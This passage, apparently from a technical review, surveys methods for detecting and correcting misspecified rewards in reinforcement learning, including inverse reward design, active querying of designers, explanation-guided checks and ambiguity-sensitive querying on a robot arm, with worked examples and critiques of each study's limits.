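In the grid study, people saw accurate or simplified versions of a correct reward. Someone checking an inferred reward has to notice when it is wrong, which may be much harder. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that crashes on 10% of trips has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward favours it over staying parked, even though the numbers look sensible. The reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

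Muslimani and colleagues propose a score that could expose such faults. A person ranks several behaviours, or mixtures of behaviours, and the score measures how well the reward's ranking agrees:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. If someone would rather leave the car parked than accept a 10% chance of a crash but otherwise agrees with the reward, five of the six pairs match and the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Potential shaping doesn't affect the score as long as all the behaviours start from the same distribution of states.

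In a study of 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, participants chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often with this score than with the reward functions alone. It also reduced their reported workload by a factor of 1.5, and 82% preferred having it. The sample is small, but the participants were specialists and the rewards were written out in full, so the result suggests that reading a reward is a poor way to judge it without examples of the behaviour it favours. The score shows that something is wrong but not which term is at fault, so a person still has to read the reward to repair it.

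### Treating a written reward as evidence

The correction methods below differ in what people must provide. The oldest needs only the reward that a designer has already written. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that designers check a reward in particular settings and can't foresee the rest. In their example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the engineer doesn't think to penalise it, and the robot later takes a shortcut through lava.

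Their method treats the written weights w̃ as evidence about the intended weights w\*. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour in the training environment that is good by the designer's real standards:

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the list of average feature totals the robot produces in training when it follows w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w\*. Computing these probabilities exactly requires comparing w̃ with every other reward the designer could have written, and each comparison requires a separate planning calculation. One approximation is to pretend the designer gave β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃ and run maximum-entropy IRL on them.

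The training maps have no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is 0 whatever reward the designer writes. The written reward therefore gives no evidence about the lava weight, so if −10, 0 and 10 were equally likely beforehand, they are equally likely afterwards. The robot then plans for the worst case. If each ordinary step loses 1 point and crossing one lava square saves four steps, the shortcut is 4 points better under a lava weight of 0 but 6 points worse under −10, so the robot goes around the lava.

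Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards are relative and the choice of zero can change which option looks safest. In preliminary tests, giving the average behaviour from training a reward of zero worked best. Taking the worst plausible reward separately at each step was also more robust than using the one reward that was worst for the whole route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot reliably avoided lava in simple grids, where it had a sensor that identified each type of ground. It also avoided squares that looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still worked well when the written reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It worked much less well when the reward used a classifier trained on grass, dirt and target, because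 the classifier could label lava as target. The designers were all simulated, and the method assumed that they made one simple kind of error.

The robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including things its owner would like, such as a second pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expected the probabilities to be mainly useful for deciding what to ask the designer next. Unlike the formula alone, the probabilities also show a reader which weights the designer's tests support and which ones nobody has tested.

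### Asking designers to choose between rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns the design of a reward into a series of questions. In the paper's example, a program buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight, a $7 non-stop one, from a list of training flights. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly picks one from that list. Inverse reward design can't infer the missing penalty, since her finished reward shows only which training flight is best.

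In the active version, Alice chooses between two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would lead to buying a $6 overnight flight and the other to buying an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't buy either flight, but her choice of the second reward shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. Questions about inferior options can reveal much more than a single choice of the best. With four candidate rewards, choosing the best has 4 possible outcomes, while ranking them all through pairwise comparisons has 24.

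The method picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. A question can list a few complete rewards for the designer to choose from, or it can fix most of the weights and let the designer adjust one or two, for example with a slider. The second kind is useful for readers because they only need to think about a few named features at a time. The method can also infer rewards more complex than those in its questions. Every question used a plain weighted sum of features, but by using the behaviour that each chosen reward produces, the method learned true rewards that also included products of features.

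Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid with 20 objects that the agent should approach or avoid. After as few as five answers, small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, even when the questions were chosen at random. Choosing them carefully improved the results further. But the answers came from a program instead of a human designer, and the program made errors at exactly the rate the method assumed. The lava problem also remains, because no question can reveal the weight of a feature that the training environment lacks.

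He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, respond to this by changing the environment. Their method searches a large set of simulated road scenes for one that would reveal especially much about the designer's aims, usually one where the current reward fails. The designer then revises the reward to suit the new scene. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in unseen scenes faster than the alternatives. The method depends on a set of scenes varied enough to include the failures that matter.

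### Checking the reasons behind a reward

An inferred reward may also be right in every recorded situation for the wrong reason. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that learns from recordings of drivers stopping for people walking dogs. Four rewards fit these recordings equally well: one for stopping only for pedestrians, one only for pedestrians with dogs, one for pedestrians or dogs, and one for any object. The rewards differ when a dog crosses alone, which never happens in the recordings.

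The check works as follows:

1. Bayesian IRL finds the most probable reward, given recordings that someone has ranked from better to worse.
2. A tester picks a recorded situation and asks for the reward there, along with how much each feature contributes.
3. If the contributions look wrong, the tester either supplies the right ones or sees an explanation from another plausible reward and says which of the two is closer.
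4. The method discards every reward that conflicts with the answer, and the cycle repeats until a reward passes all the tests.

If the explanation of the car's response to a person with a dog gives the dog almost no weight, the tester can predict, without collecting a recording of a dog alone, that the car won't stop for one.

Mahmud and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, one correct explanation from the tester removes all ambiguity. This result is limited because the explanation is the list of weights, so the tester has simply supplied the reward. If the explanation gives only the size of each contribution and not its sign, as some saliency maps do, up to 2ᵈ rewards remain for d features. Asking the tester to compare two explanations is more realistic. If the explanations are random, each comparison halves the remaining set of rewards on average, so seven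 comparisons should remove about 99% of the original set.

The method used 64 comparisons for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks. Its five test domains were small simulations whose training data left out something important. In one, the agent collects coins and avoids enemies, and the training data always show them in the same colours. When the colours changed, an agent using a reward learned from ranked recordings alone earned 0 on average, compared with 29.1 using a reward corrected with comparisons and 29.3 using the true reward. Adding recordings beyond a certain number did not help, because the new ones left out the same thing.

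Mahmud and colleagues report no experiments with human testers, who may well be less reliable. The programmers whom Kaufman and colleagues studied recognised only 49% of incorrect assertions, and people might find a plausible list of contributions as hard to reject. For weighted sums, Mahmud and colleagues' method also gives zero probability to any reward that conflicts with an answer, so a single wrong comparison can permanently rule out the true reward.

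### When a feature varies between demonstrations

Demonstrations alone may not show the observer which feature to ask about. Suppose someone guides a robot arm that is carrying coffee across a table, and the arm passes close to a laptop on some trips and far from it on others. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Standard IRL gives the laptop a small weight in both cases.

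Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the difference by giving each feature its own level of attention:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)).

Here θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect it, and φᵢ(τ) is its total along trajectory τ. Behaviour depends only on the product βᵢθᵢ, which is 0 both for a feature that doesn't matter (θᵢ = 0) and for one that the person neglected (βᵢ = 0). This kind of ambiguity is common throughout inverse reinforcement learning, and the paper's method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), resolves it by asking the person.

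ASQ first uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to remove features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task. It then calculates how much each remaining feature varies across demonstrations. The same variance may be high for one feature and ordinary for another, so ASQ compares it with two reference distributions. To build these, the researchers simulated demonstrators attending to each possible subset of the features, repeatedly sampled ten demonstrations, and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator attended to it and when they didn't.

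The comparison gives a probability for every possible set of neglected features. Suppose there are two features, laptop distance and cup tilt, and all sets are equally likely in advance. The observed variance in laptop distance has a likelihood of 0.2 if the person attended to the laptop and 1.0 if not. For cup tilt, the corresponding likelihoods are 2.0 and 0.5.

| Neglected features | Likelihood | Probability |
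|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4 | 13% |
| Laptop distance | 1.0 × 2.0 = 2.0 | 67% |
| Cup tilt | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 3% |
| Both | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 17% |

ASQ picks the most probable set and inserts it into a sentence template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". The person then gives new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

Finally, ASQ fits one set of weights θ to all the demonstrations but sets the attention level β differently for the old and new ones. In the old demonstrations, β is low for the named feature and high for the others, and in the new ones it is the reverse. Suppose the arm keeps its distance from the laptop in five of ten old demonstrations and in four of five new ones. Pooling them gives 9 out of 15, and log-odds of ln(9/6) = 0.41 in favour of keeping away. If the old demonstrations are ignored for this feature, the log-odds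 are ln 4 = 1.39. The estimate of how much the person cares about cup tilt still comes from the old demonstrations.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ on a simulated arm carrying a cup past a laptop and a person. The four features that mattered were distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height above the table and cup tilt. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more in response to requests. When the demonstrator ignored one feature, ASQ learned better rewards in all four cases than a method that made requests about randomly chosen features, and it did nearly as well as a version that was given the ignored feature. When the demonstrator ignored two features, ASQ's advantage varied with the pair. ASQ also continued to perform well when the researchers added four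 irrelevant objects, such as an apple and a fork.

The simulated demonstrators followed the same model that generated the reference distributions, and they either attended fully to a feature or ignored it. Human attention is probably less clear-cut, so detection may be harder with real people.

In the user study, which did not test detection, twelve people guided a real Franka robot arm under three conditions. In the first, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the second, it first showed how it would currently do the task (a rollout). In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, which was always the right one. The researchers told everyone in advance that all four features mattered. Under each condition, each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, for a total of 216. The study measured reward change on a scale where 1 is the whole range of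 true rewards among the test trajectories.

| Condition | Change in reward | Workload score | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Named feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Only the condition with a named feature improved the reward, and its advantage over the other two was statistically significant. But the gain was about 2% of the range, and it depended on the reweighting, which the researchers applied only in that condition. Without reweighting, the reward changed by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they reweighted the data in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

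Merker and colleagues argue that the reweighting is justified only after an explanation, since otherwise nobody knows what the person was attending to. That is reasonable, but it means the study shows the value of the whole procedure, not that the explanation alone elicited better demonstrations. With an explanation, the average distance from the laptop was almost unchanged (0.380, versus 0.378 without one), but the spread between people more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.137. The explanation identified the right feature but not what the robot needed to know about it. Some participants took it as a request to keep as far away as possible, and others as a request to show a safe working distance.

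The explanation did affect what people concentrated on. Most who received it reported emphasising the named feature, whereas those who watched a rollout often misidentified the problem. Yet as many people preferred the rollout, because it gave them a specific movement to correct. The differences in workload and preferences were not significant. A robot could show its planned movement and also name the feature it is unsure about.

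### Asking for a choice instead of a demonstration

Someone who neglected a feature once may do so again, and guiding a robot's arm is hard work. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up published in October, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead ask people to choose between two movements. The robot keeps what the demonstrations showed about the features people paid attention to, discards its estimates for neglected features and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. The usual rule for picking informative questions then favours pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features. If the robot kept its mistaken estimates, it would use the first few questions to correct them. The robot also tells people which features to focus on when they choose.

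In simulation, the revised starting estimates beat the standard approach by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, both these estimates and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. This is better evidence for explanations than the first study provides. However, the calculation assumes that people who have heard an explanation ignore everything else. If the robot asks a user about distance from a person and the user rejects a movement because it tilts the cup, the robot will attribute the answer to distance.

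### What a correction can miss

All these methods start from a list of features that someone has supplied. In the robot studies, the language model can shorten this list but not extend it. It is instructed to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome from ignoring it, so an owner with an unusual wish, such as keeping the cup away from a treasured bowl, might never be asked about it. Feature traces could add a missing feature, but only after someone notices that it is missing.

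The variance test detects neglected features by their high variation, so it can miss a feature that is underspecified because the training scenes hardly vary it. If the laptop is always at the far end of the table, every demonstration stays well away from it, and the low variance could be mistaken for careful attention. Inverse reward design handles this case better because it leaves a weight uncertain when the training environment gives no evidence about it.

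A wrong explanation could do more harm than no explanation. Nobody has tested how people respond when ASQ names a feature they had attended to. They would probably comply with its request for more demonstrations, because it sounds reasonable and they can't see how the robot chose the feature. The reweighting would then discount their original, careful demonstrations of that feature, while the feature they had neglected would keep its mistaken weight. The robot could give people a chance to disagree by asking "did you mean to vary this?" before it requests more demonstrations. Merker and colleagues suggest a similar extension, in which the robot first asks whether the uncertain features matter.

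Finally, a correction may reflect a new preference. ASQ assumes that the weights θ are the same in the old and new demonstrations and that only attention has changed. But someone who didn't care about the laptop last week and has since bought an expensive one would produce the same record, with five careful trips out of ten followed by four out of five. So would someone who took the robot's question as a hint that the laptop ought to matter. The reweighting gives roughly the right current weight for the named feature in any of these cases, because the old demonstrations have little influence on it. If the owner's other preferences have also changed, their inferred weights will remain outdated because they still depend on the old demonstrations.

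The distinction matters more to anyone using the reward to track a person's aims, who would otherwise record a change as a correction, or the reverse. Inverse reward design has the same difficulty when a designer revises a reward, because He and Dragan's method treats every revision as evidence about one fixed set of aims. A partial check is to ask for new demonstrations about a feature that seemed well specified the first time. If its weight also moves, neglect is an unlikely explanation, and either the person's preferences have changed or the questions are influencing the answers.
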